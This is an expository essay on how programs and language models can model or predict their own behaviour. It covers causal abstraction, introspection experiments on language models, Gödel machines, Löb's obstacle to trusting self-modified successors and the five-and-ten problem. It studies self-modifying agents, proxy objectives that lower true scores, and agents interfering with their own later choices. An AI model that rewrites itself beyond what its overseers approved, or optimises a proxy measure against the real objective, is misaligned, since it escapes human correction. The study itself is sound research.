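P and Q give the same outputs and have the same total after every pass. But if the total starts at 1, every answer of P flips while Q's answers stay the same, because Q overwrites the starting value on the first pass. Predicting what an edit will do therefore requires knowing how each value depends on the one before it, which can't be determined from the outputs or even from a complete log of the totals.

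Somebody who knows why the rule holds for P can do much better, although how well they do depends on which reason they know. The proof by algebra uses the formula n(n+1)/2 for the total. It extends easily to a different starting value, and to replacing i with i + 1, which adds n to the total. Replacing i with i² requires a new formula, n(n+1)(2n+1)/6, and i³ requires another.

Another proof follows the loop. Adding an even number never changes whether the total is even, and adding an odd number always does. The final total is therefore even exactly when P has added an even number of odd numbers. The number of odd numbers up to n is n/2, rounded up, which is even exactly when n ends in 00 or 11 in binary.

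This second explanation covers every power of i at once, because a power of i is odd exactly when i is. In fact it covers every polynomial in i with whole-number coefficients, since whether such a polynomial is odd depends only on whether i is odd. All these infinitely many edits lead to just four patterns of output, each of which repeats after four inputs:

| Examples of the added term | Which terms are odd | Outputs for n = 1, 2, 3, 4 |
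|---|---|---|
| i, i², i³ | those with i odd | odd, odd, even, even |
| i + 1 | those with i even | even, odd, odd, even |
| i² + i | none | even, even, even, even |
| 2i + 1 | all | odd, even, odd, even |

An odd starting value flips every entry in the last column, which makes eight possible behaviours in total.

Sometimes the explanation saves far more work than the two-digit rule does. Suppose the loop adds the ith prime number instead of i. To run this program on one billion, a computer would have to find the first billion primes. But 2 is the only even prime, so the program adds 2 and 999,999,999 odd numbers, and outputs "odd".

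A program can meet the criterion for one class of edits but not another. If someone edits the last line so that P reports whether the total is divisible by 3, knowing which terms are odd doesn't help. Predicting the new output requires tracking remainders after division by 3.

### When a simpler model is faithful

The explanation that follows the loop amounts to a simpler model of P, which replaces the total with a single bit (0 for even, 1 for odd) that flips whenever P adds an odd number. Researchers call such a model a causal abstraction if it reacts to interventions in the same way as the original.

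Let τ be the map that simplifies a state of the original, here by keeping only whether the total is even. Let ω be the map that turns an intervention on the original into one on the simpler model. The model H is faithful to the program L if, for every input u and every allowed intervention e,

τ(L(u, e)) = H(u′, ω(e)),

where u′ is the input as H receives it. Intervening and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then intervening. In the run on 5 with the total set to 7 after the third pass, P ends with 16, which simplifies to 0. In the simpler model, 7 becomes a bit of 1. Adding 4 leaves it at 1, and adding 5 turns it to 0, so both routes agree.

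Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for coarse-graining cellular automata also compares two routes, but it only has to hold when nobody interferes. As with their automata, a faithful simpler model isn't necessarily faster. For example, updating the bit n times takes about as many steps as running P. The speedup comes from counting the odd numbers without listing them.

Beckers and Halpern show that the equation isn't enough if one may freely choose ω and the allowed interventions. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in one room, while in another room the switch and the lamp are unconnected. In the first room, the only allowed intervention is to set the switch. In the second, one may only set the switch and the lamp together, both on or both off. If ω pairs these interventions, each room counts as a simplification of the other, because no allowed intervention would reveal the difference.

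Their remedy is to let τ determine ω. An intervention on the original corresponds to an intervention on the simpler model only if τ maps the states that the first leaves possible onto exactly the states that the second leaves possible. Setting P's total to 7 leaves possible every state in which the total is 7. τ maps these onto every state in which the bit is 1, so the intervention can correspond only to setting the bit to 1.

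Even with this remedy, a sensible simplification may be faithful for only some interventions. One example describes an object by its velocity, height and mass, and simplifies this to its kinetic and potential energy. At a velocity and height of 1, changing the mass from 1 to 2 doubles both energies. But setting the mass alone does not determine either energy, because the velocity and height could still be anything, so τ matches this intervention with doing nothing. The simpler model then wrongly predicts that the energies stay the same. It is faithful if every intervention must set all three quantities at once.

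### Maps that do all the work

Another danger is that the map τ can itself be complicated. For example, under a sufficiently powerful map, Krumm and Müller's clock counts as a simulation of any machine. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for neural networks and causal abstraction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

They consider a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher chooses an invertible function, called an alignment map, for each layer. The map rearranges the layer's numbers so that separate groups hold the algorithm's variables. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the group for one variable with its value from a run on a different input, and undoes the rearrangement. The swap succeeds if the network's output then matches what the algorithm would output after the corresponding change.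 The score is the share of successes over many swaps.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment maps can be any invertible functions, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under some mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may lose information about the input, every output must be reachable from some state of each layer, and the network must have enough neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Roughly, a map can then recover the whole input from a layer, compute what the algorithm would do, and select a state that leads to the required output, so almost all of the algorithm's computation happens in the map rather than in the network.

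The experiments go further than the theorem because some of the networks couldn't do the task at all. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Powerful maps reached a perfect score on language models with random weights. On a simpler task with two possible answers, such maps scored over 80 per cent on small networks with random weights. A high score therefore can't show that a network carries out an algorithm if the map is unrestricted.

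Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the trivial result. In a language model with 410 million parameters, the score with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, whereas the score with an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout. But evidence suggests that some networks store information non-linearly, which linear maps would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may add some ability that the network lacks.

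Testing a map on new material is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Their theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can use some examples to learn a map that works on others. This is a strong reply to the experiment with names, though some of their maps did work on unseen inputs of the same kind.

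Nobody resolved the older debate about how to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but for a program that predicts itself, the speed criterion settles part of it. The program has to compute the map as part of its self-model, and a map that repeats the whole run saves no time. The map for P's total keeps only the last binary digit, which takes almost no computation.

It also helps to specify the edits in the program's own terms before choosing a simpler model. "Start the total at 1" refers to P's text, so it means the same thing whichever map is used. But in the tests on networks, the map determines which numbers the researcher changes. Source code is already divided into named variables and separate lines, whereas nobody yet knows the right way to divide up a trained network.

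### Rice's theorem and unrestricted edits

No self-model can predict the effects of every possible edit, because of Rice's theorem. Some properties of a program depend only on the function it computes, such as whether it outputs "even" on input 3. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program text whether the property holds.

For the proof, suppose that D is a program that always answers correctly. Let A be a program with the property and B one without it. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program e that works as follows:

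1. It obtains its own text.
2. It runs D on this text.
3. If D answers that e has the property, e goes on to behave exactly like B. Otherwise it behaves exactly like A.

D always answers, so e computes either B's function or A's. If D answers yes, e lacks the property, and if D answers no, e has it. D is wrong about e either way, so no such D exists.

If E includes every edit, an edit can turn P into any program by replacing the whole text. A self-model that could always tell whether the edited program outputs "even" on input 3 would then decide this property for all programs, which is impossible. Even the effects of inserting one line cannot always be predicted, because the line can first run any program q on any input x. If q stops, the edited P behaves as before, and if q runs forever, the edited P never outputs anything. A self-model that predicted the result of every such edit would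 solve the halting problem.

One could require correct answers only when the edited program stops. A universal machine meets that requirement by running the edited program, but this is slow. A much faster self-model would have to predict the result of every program that stops in a fraction of that program's running time, which the diagonal argument rules out. The class of edits therefore has to be limited, and the limits need a better justification than that they leave only easy questions.

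### Which edits to allow

The effects of an edit can be very hard to predict even if the edit is short. Suppose an edit makes P add an extra 1 whenever i is an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that there is no such number. The edit takes only one line, and the edited program always stops. But proving that the edit never changes an answer would also prove the conjecture, because the smallest counterexample would change an answer.

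Limiting the kind of edit works better. Setting P's total to a whole number at chosen passes can never stop the loop from ending, so a right answer always exists and running the edited program would find it. Changing i is riskier, because the loop may never end if somebody sets i back to 1 after every pass. Replacing the added term with a polynomial can't stop the loop from ending either, and one explanation covers infinitely many such edits.

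Researchers who study networks often intervene on a part only by setting it to values it could take on some other input. Sutter and colleagues call these input-restricted interventions. The limit makes sense for networks, since a value that never occurs in normal use might push the network into a state that reveals little about how it usually works. It is too strict for P, because the total after the third pass is 6 on every input, so copying it from another run changes nothing. Only the final total differs between runs.

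The purpose of the self-model is probably the best guide to which class of changes to test. Beckers and Halpern, for example, suggest allowing interventions on variables that are under our control. If the worry is memory faults, the class should contain changes to stored bits, and if a program rewrites itself, the class should contain the rewrites it might choose. The class still has to be fixed before the test, because someone who picks the changes afterwards can always find some whose effects a given self-model predicts well.

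### Language models that predict their own answers

Language models are neural networks that continue a text piece by piece. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested models that companies have since replaced, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model to predict a property of its answer to a prompt, such as the answer's second character or whether it would be an even number. The models had to reply at once, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave each model the prompt separately and checked whether the prediction was right.

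At first the models did about as well as somebody who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues trained each one further on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. To find out whether a model knows something about itself that an outsider can't learn from examples, they also trained the models to predict each other:

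| Model predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

More examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model's own behaviour. It also changed the model's answers to other prompts. On those prompts, the model's self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A fixed record of its former answers would have matched the old behaviour better, so its predictions must have relied on something that changed along with its answers.

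Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A network computes in layers, and the early layers might work out the answer while later ones extract its second character. This would explain why the predictions changed along with the behaviour, since any change to the answer would also change the simulated answer. It would also explain why the models failed when the output was too long to simulate in one pass through the layers. When asked for the main character of a story they would write or the length of a response, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

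The experiments therefore give no evidence of a shortcut. Predicting the second character of a one-word answer takes a model about as much computation as giving the answer. A shortcut would be most useful for long stories, but the models failed on those.

The second experiment also doesn't meet the criterion for edits. It involves a change to the program, but the altered model predicted its own current behaviour. Testing the criterion would require asking the original model, before the extra training, how the training would change its answers. Binder and colleagues came closer to a what-if question when they tested whether a model could predict that a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

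Researchers also dispute whether an advantage in self-prediction shows that a model introspects. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may predict each other poorly simply because their training differed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model has special access to the concepts it has learned, but finds no evidence in the self-prediction results that the model is aware of its own processing. It also reports an earlier test by Laine and colleagues, in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow, and all did only slightly better than chance.

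### Predicting interventions on a network's activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the criterion in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They changed activations inside a language model, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and trained a second copy of the model to predict the effect.

Given "Paris is the capital of", the model continues with "France". Li and colleagues also ran it on "Rome is the capital of", copied the activations for one word from a block of layers, and put them into the run about Paris. They chose the examples so that this changed the answer, for instance to "Italy", in about half of them. A second copy of the model, called the explainer, received the original sentence, the place of the change and the inserted activations, and had to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

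The table below shows the results with Qwen3-8B as the model under study. The last column is for a simpler task, in which the explainer had to predict how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint such as "Hint: A".

| Explainer | Changed activation: fully correct | Removed hint: fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
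| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Changing an activation is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and the explainer predicts its effect without running the altered model. In this respect, Li and colleagues' experiment fits the criterion better than Binder and colleagues' does. But it tests self-knowledge only loosely, because training changed the explainer while the model under study stayed fixed. They acknowledge this and use "self-explaining" in a loose sense.

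The explainer might still be simulating the altered run. It has nearly the same weights as the model and receives the same sentence, so its layers could repeat much of the model's computation. One result makes an exact simulation unlikely. Li and colleagues trained another explainer without giving it the inserted activation, and it was still fully correct 59.9 per cent of the time. It couldn't have simulated the change without that value, so most of the success probably came from other knowledge, such as which words matter and which answers are likely. That knowledge may count as a rough shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show that it saves time, because the explainer is as large as the model and the run it predicts is short.

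A further result suggests that another model with similar internal workings can explain a model's features as well as the model itself can. On the separate task of describing what kinds of text activate a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, a difference too small to matter. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but it reached 74.1 after the researchers fitted a translation between the two models' activations.

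### Stored facts and shared machinery

A model may sometimes recall a fact about itself instead of simulating itself or working out an answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for the options' attributes. When asked in a separate conversation how heavily they had weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Without this training, the same models' answers correlated at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about people's preferences doesn't explain the result.

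These weights help answer what-if questions because they indicate how much a choice would shift if one attribute changed. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that the training may also have stored a description of the new preferences, which the models then looked up. This lookup is fast, so it would be a good shortcut by the speed criterion, but it would give wrong answers after an edit that changed the weights and not the description. Editing the weights could therefore distinguish a stored description from a report that depends on the decision process.

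Two papers from October 2026 look inside the model for such dependence. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* trains models to report low-level signals in their own activations, where researchers can easily check what causes the report. It leaves open whether models without such training have access to themselves that outsiders lack. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes testing whether a model uses some of the same internal structure to make a decision and to report on it.

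One would expect self-simulation to involve shared structure, but a model could also pass a test for it with a shortcut that reuses a few parts of the decision process. A self-model that predicts every output could still fail the test, as the two-digit rule would, because it has nothing in common with P's loop.

The evidence for special self-access remains mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, concludes that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. Among the negative results, it cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models judged their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their outputs are, no more accurately than that of other models.

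## Programs that rewrite themselves or weigh actions they will not take

In the experiments on language models, researchers made the changes regardless of what the models predicted. A program that edits its own code has to predict the result of an edit first, then use that prediction to decide whether to make it. A program that chooses between actions must similarly work out what would follow from outputs it will never produce.

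### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, describes an idealised program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be crude, and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the cost of each instruction, the environment as far as the designer knows it, and a utility function. The utility function gives a number to each possible future, such as the total reward the machine can expect. The machine then works as follows:

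1. The searcher runs many short programs that write proofs. Each can also propose a rewrite.
2. The machine checks whether a proof ends in a statement of one particular form, that running the proposed rewrite at time t gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. If so, and if there is still enough time before t, the machine waits until t and runs the rewrite, which may replace all the software, including the proof searcher.

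If the machine leaves its code as it is, the old searcher keeps running and may find other rewrites later. A proof that switching now is better therefore takes all those later rewrites into account, and Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal. This is weaker than it sounds, because switching to a mediocre rewrite today can still be the better choice if the searcher would need a million years to find a far better one. Schmidhuber also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but he seems to need a stronger assumption, because a consistent system can still prove a false statement about a rewrite.

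The machine needs surprisingly little information about its new version. Suppose its problem solver is P, with a queue of inputs to answer, and utility falls with every step and falls heavily with every wrong answer. To replace P's loop with the two-digit rule, the machine has to prove that the rule gives the same outputs, that it takes only a few steps per binary digit, and that the queue contains some large numbers. It doesn't need any of those numbers or outputs, or the utility of either version. Schmidhuber's own example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. He thinks it may be easy to prove that this rewrite is worthwhile without calculating how much it is worth.

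The machine can also read part of its own memory and add what it finds to a proof as a theorem. Reading takes time, so if the machine starts at step 7,770,000, the theorem might describe its memory at step 7,775,555. Some values, such as the pointer to the current instruction, change while the machine is reading them, but it can sometimes deduce them from its code.

Hutter's search also looks for provably better programs, but it can never change its own search procedure, so it keeps its enormous constants. A Gödel machine can remove them if it proves that doing so is worthwhile.

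### Improvements that nobody can prove

Suppose the problem solver tests whether each even number it meets is the sum of two primes, and treats any exception differently. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the machine could delete the test and save time without changing any answer. But if wrong answers are penalized heavily enough, it has to prove the conjecture first, at least for the numbers it will meet. Assigning the conjecture a high probability doesn't help, because the machine's probabilities are about the environment, not mathematics. If the conjecture is true but can't be proved from the axioms, and no other argument justifies the deletion, the machine keeps the test for as long as it runs.

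Schmidhuber accepts that the machine ignores improvements it cannot prove useful, and mentions Blum's speed-up theorem as a source of them. He argues that people can't do much without a proof either. This is hard to believe, because engineers constantly install faster routines that they have tested but not proved correct. One of Schmidhuber's own earlier methods kept changes that had sped up the learner's rewards and undid the others. He objects that testing a behaviour may take up the learner's whole life. That is a good reason to want a proof before an irreversible change, but not before a change to a subroutine that the machine could try for an hour and then undo.

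### Judging a more capable successor

A program that rewrites itself to reason better cannot work out exactly what the new version will do. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, is named after the problem of reasoning reliably about such a successor. It starts from the Vingean principle, which holds that a program able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The principle is about predicting the successor's actions in general, since a simple program can easily be right about one particular action.

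Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. Arbital also says that arguments of this kind should mention the successor's actions only in general statements, such as "every action it takes is safe". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced the paper, concedes that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but defends proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning.

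### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose a parent program takes an action only after proving in an axiom system T that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule, also using T. The parent can't list the successor's actions, so it tries to argue generally that the successor does only what T proves to be safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that everything the successor does is therefore safe.

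The parent cannot prove the middle step. Write □X for "T proves X". The parent needs □X → X, "if T proves X, then X", for every X of the form "action a is safe". Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that if T proves □X → X, then T already proves X. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as Kleene's programs do:

1. Assume that T proves □X → X.
2. Let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to □L → X. In words, L is "if T proves this sentence, then X".
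3. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → X, which is equivalent to L. T also proves □L, because it can check the proof of L. From these two, T proves X. So □L → □X.
4. Lines 1 and 3 together give □L → X.
5. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → X. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. T can check that proof, so T proves □L.
7. From lines 5 and 6, T proves X.

So the parent can trust a proof in T that an action is safe only if it can prove the action safe without that trust. It would have to check the successor's actions one at a time, which the general argument was supposed to avoid. Adding □X → X to T as an axiom for every X would make T inconsistent, because T would then prove every X, including "0 = 1".

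A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so the parent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system. But if the parent starts with the strongest of eleven systems, each able to prove only the next weaker one sound, the tenth successor uses the weakest system, T, and can't approve another successor this way.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that even before a program changes itself, it can't affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses. This affects some rewrites of a Gödel machine more than others. If a rewrite replaces only P's loop, the machine may be able to prove that both versions would make the same later rewrites, so it doesn't need to trust that those rewrites are good. But a rewrite that speeds up the proof searcher makes later rewrites happen sooner, which is useful only if they are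 good. Proving that in general seems to require the trust that Löb's theorem rules out, so this rewrite, which Schmidhuber gives as an easy example, may not be easy to justify.

The forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* reduces the problem to a line of agents that each choose to continue, quit or explode. Quitting is worth 0 and exploding is worth −10. If agent n continues, it earns 2⁻ⁿ plus whatever the next agent's choice is worth. If all of them continue, the first agent gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. If the fifth explodes, the first gets about −9. Each agent acts only on proofs about these amounts, so to continue, it needs a proof that the later agents won't explode. The natural argument is that they too act only on proofs, but this again assumes that whatever is provable is true.

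### Ways round the obstacle

Designers can build agents that trust their successors without a proof that the trust is justified. *Embedded Agency* warns that such agents tend to be consistent but may put off a task forever. Suppose the agent or one of its successors must press a button, on any day. Today's agent trusts tomorrow's to press it, so it does nothing. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, as does every later one, so none of them ever presses the button.

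Other proposals keep the proofs but need stronger assumptions or a more careful arrangement of systems. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none has less than a fixed level of deductive power. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) put a principle of the form "if X is provable, then X" into HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. To extend it to systems that replace themselves, they assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, infinite sets so big that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead offers two logics of knowledge and belief designed to escape Löb's theorem. It identifies the rules the theorem depends on, including the one used in line 3, that whatever is provable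 is provably provable.

Another way to avoid the problem is to reason with probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents an approach by Paul Christiano, and Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to show when an agent has no reason to tamper with its own later choices. Their agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility. It knows that it will follow this rule later, but not which action the rule will select. It can't expect an action it forces now to do better than whichever action the rule will select, so it never strictly prefers to interfere with itself.

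The result needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one later choice. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it, without knowing which choice it will make. Demski and his co-authors compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They call their proofs sketches.

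Some schemes require less trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes one that needs only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a system should attach a proof to every change it makes to itself. If a fixed checker outside the system's reach examines these proofs, the system avoids the problem of approving a new checker, but the checker can't improve. This looks like the best compromise in practice, since a proof checker can be small and most of the gains come from improving other parts of the system.

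### Guarantees instead of predictions

The criterion for edits required a self-model to give the output Pₑ(n) for every edit e and input n. A program that rewrites itself often needs only a statement about all the outputs at once, such as "the new version always agrees with the old one and is never slower". This can be true and useful even if the program can't predict a single output. Rice's theorem still rules out a method that judges every possible edit, but a program that chooses its own edits can reject those it can't judge.

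This freedom makes successful self-rewriting weak evidence of understanding. A program that only deletes unused lines could have a perfect record. A guarantee also covers only the properties it specifies. A Gödel machine won't replace its utility function with one that gives absurd rewards, because it judges the replacement by its current function. But if the current function measures the wrong thing, proofs about it offer no protection. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result in which a system's true score falls because the proxy measure differs from the objective, even though the system never modifies its goals.

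### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* shows how an agent that reasons by proof about its own source code can end up with the five. Let A be the agent's output and U the amount it receives. The universe is a program that outputs whatever the agent outputs, so U = A, and both programs have access to each other's code. The agent works like this:

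```
search all proofs up to a large fixed length for a statement
  "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", with x > y
if there is one, output 5; otherwise output 10
```

The possible values of x and y are 0, 5 and 10. One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten. But let C be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The agent can reason as follows:

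1. Suppose there is a proof of C.
2. Then my search succeeds, so I output 5, and A = 5.
3. The universe copies my output, so U = 5. The first half of C is true.
4. Since A = 5, "A = 10" is false. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of C is true as well.
5. Therefore, if C is provable, C is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.
7. My search finds the proof, and I output 5.

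The agent searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, so line 6 strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch proved one in 2016, and the argument holds if the agent's length limit is high enough.

The agent has made no logical mistake. C is true, but only because the agent takes the five, and "If A = 10 then U = 10" is true for the same reason. If an outsider edited the agent to output 10, it would receive ten dollars. The agent needed to evaluate the effect of that intervention, but it used an ordinary logical "if" instead.

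Changing how the agent searches for proofs can help in easy cases. An agent that accepts any proof comparing the two actions, and tries short proofs first, will soon prove that taking 5 leads to 5 and taking 10 leads to 10. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a circular proof can also be short, and gets hardly any longer when the universe becomes harder to analyse. If the universe does a long and pointless calculation before it copies the agent's output, the agent may find the circular proof first.

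Doubt about the hardware doesn't reliably help either. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may expect a right turn to end badly because it would be malfunctioning. If that is why it turns left, its reasoning has gone wrong in much the same way as before.

### Acting against a proof of one's own action

In a standard remedy, known as playing chicken with the universe, the agent first searches for a proof that it won't take the five and for a proof that it won't take the ten. If it finds either, it immediately takes the action that the proof rules out. This resembles the contrarian program, except that the agent reacts only to proofs and should never find one.

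The new step blocks the circular argument. C and U = A together imply that A isn't 10, because otherwise U would be both 0 and 10. So if the agent's axioms proved C, they would also prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. Provided the first search covers slightly longer proofs than the second, the agent would find that proof and take the ten. The axioms would then prove this too, making them inconsistent. Consistent axioms therefore don't prove C within the search limit. The same reasoning rules out every other statement that would make the agent take the five, so the agent takes the ten.

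In exchange, the agent loses the ability to prove what it will do. An outsider who also assumes that the axioms are consistent can follow the argument above and predict that the agent will take the ten, but the agent can't prove from its axioms that they are consistent. It also has to complete an enormous search before it picks up a bill. If its axioms are inconsistent, it may prove that it won't take some terrible action, and then take it.

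The remedy also conflicts with the guarantees that a self-rewriting program needs. Suppose "explode" is on the agent's list of actions, and its parent uses the same axioms. If the parent proved within the search limit that the agent never explodes, the agent would find the same proof and explode. The agent can't have the guarantee "I will receive at least ten dollars" either, because it implies that the agent won't take the five. A designer can leave "explode" off the list, but then the agent doesn't weigh it as an option.

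A less drastic method is for the program to take each action at random on rare occasions and learn from the results. This keeps the alternatives possible, but the program will sometimes take bad ones. It can also mislead, because an action taken rarely and at random may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. For example, an employer who could read a security guard's code might overlook a tiny chance of theft but refuse to hire a guard who steals as a policy.

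### Whether it helps to know one's output

The five-and-ten problem suggests that it is harmful for an agent to know its output in advance. Let A be the agent's action and U its payoff. Once the agent has proved that A = 5, it can prove "if A = 10 then U = y" for any y. Conditional probabilities fail similarly. The probability of U = 10 given A = 10 is the probability of both divided by the probability of A = 10, and this is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it will take the five. Demski and colleagues define the value of an action by supposing "I do this", and note that the supposition is neither contradictory nor empty as long as the agent doesn't know the details of its own policy.

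The opposite view is that this knowledge is harmless and can even help. Someone who knows they will take the ten can still say what would happen if they took the five. Likewise, a program that knows P outputs "even" on one billion, and that starting the total at 1 flips every answer, can infer that the edited program outputs "odd". Schmidhuber's machine evaluates its own choice in this way. A single bit determines whether it switches to the rewrite, and it has to prove a statement that compares the futures that follow from setting that bit to 1 and to 0. The comparison makes sense even if the bit's true value is already fixed.

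The second view seems right about interventions. Knowing its own output harms an agent that treats "if I did this" as a logical implication or a conditional probability, but not one that treats it as an edit. The agent still has to decide which edit it means. Suppose an agent runs in two places and receives ten dollars if both copies output 10, five if both output 5, and nothing if they differ. If the agent outputs 5, setting one copy's output to 10 during the run would earn it nothing, but editing the shared source code to output 10 would earn it ten dollars. *Embedded Agency* raises the same question about two robots with identical code and experiences, and leaves open whether each should reason as if it controlled both.
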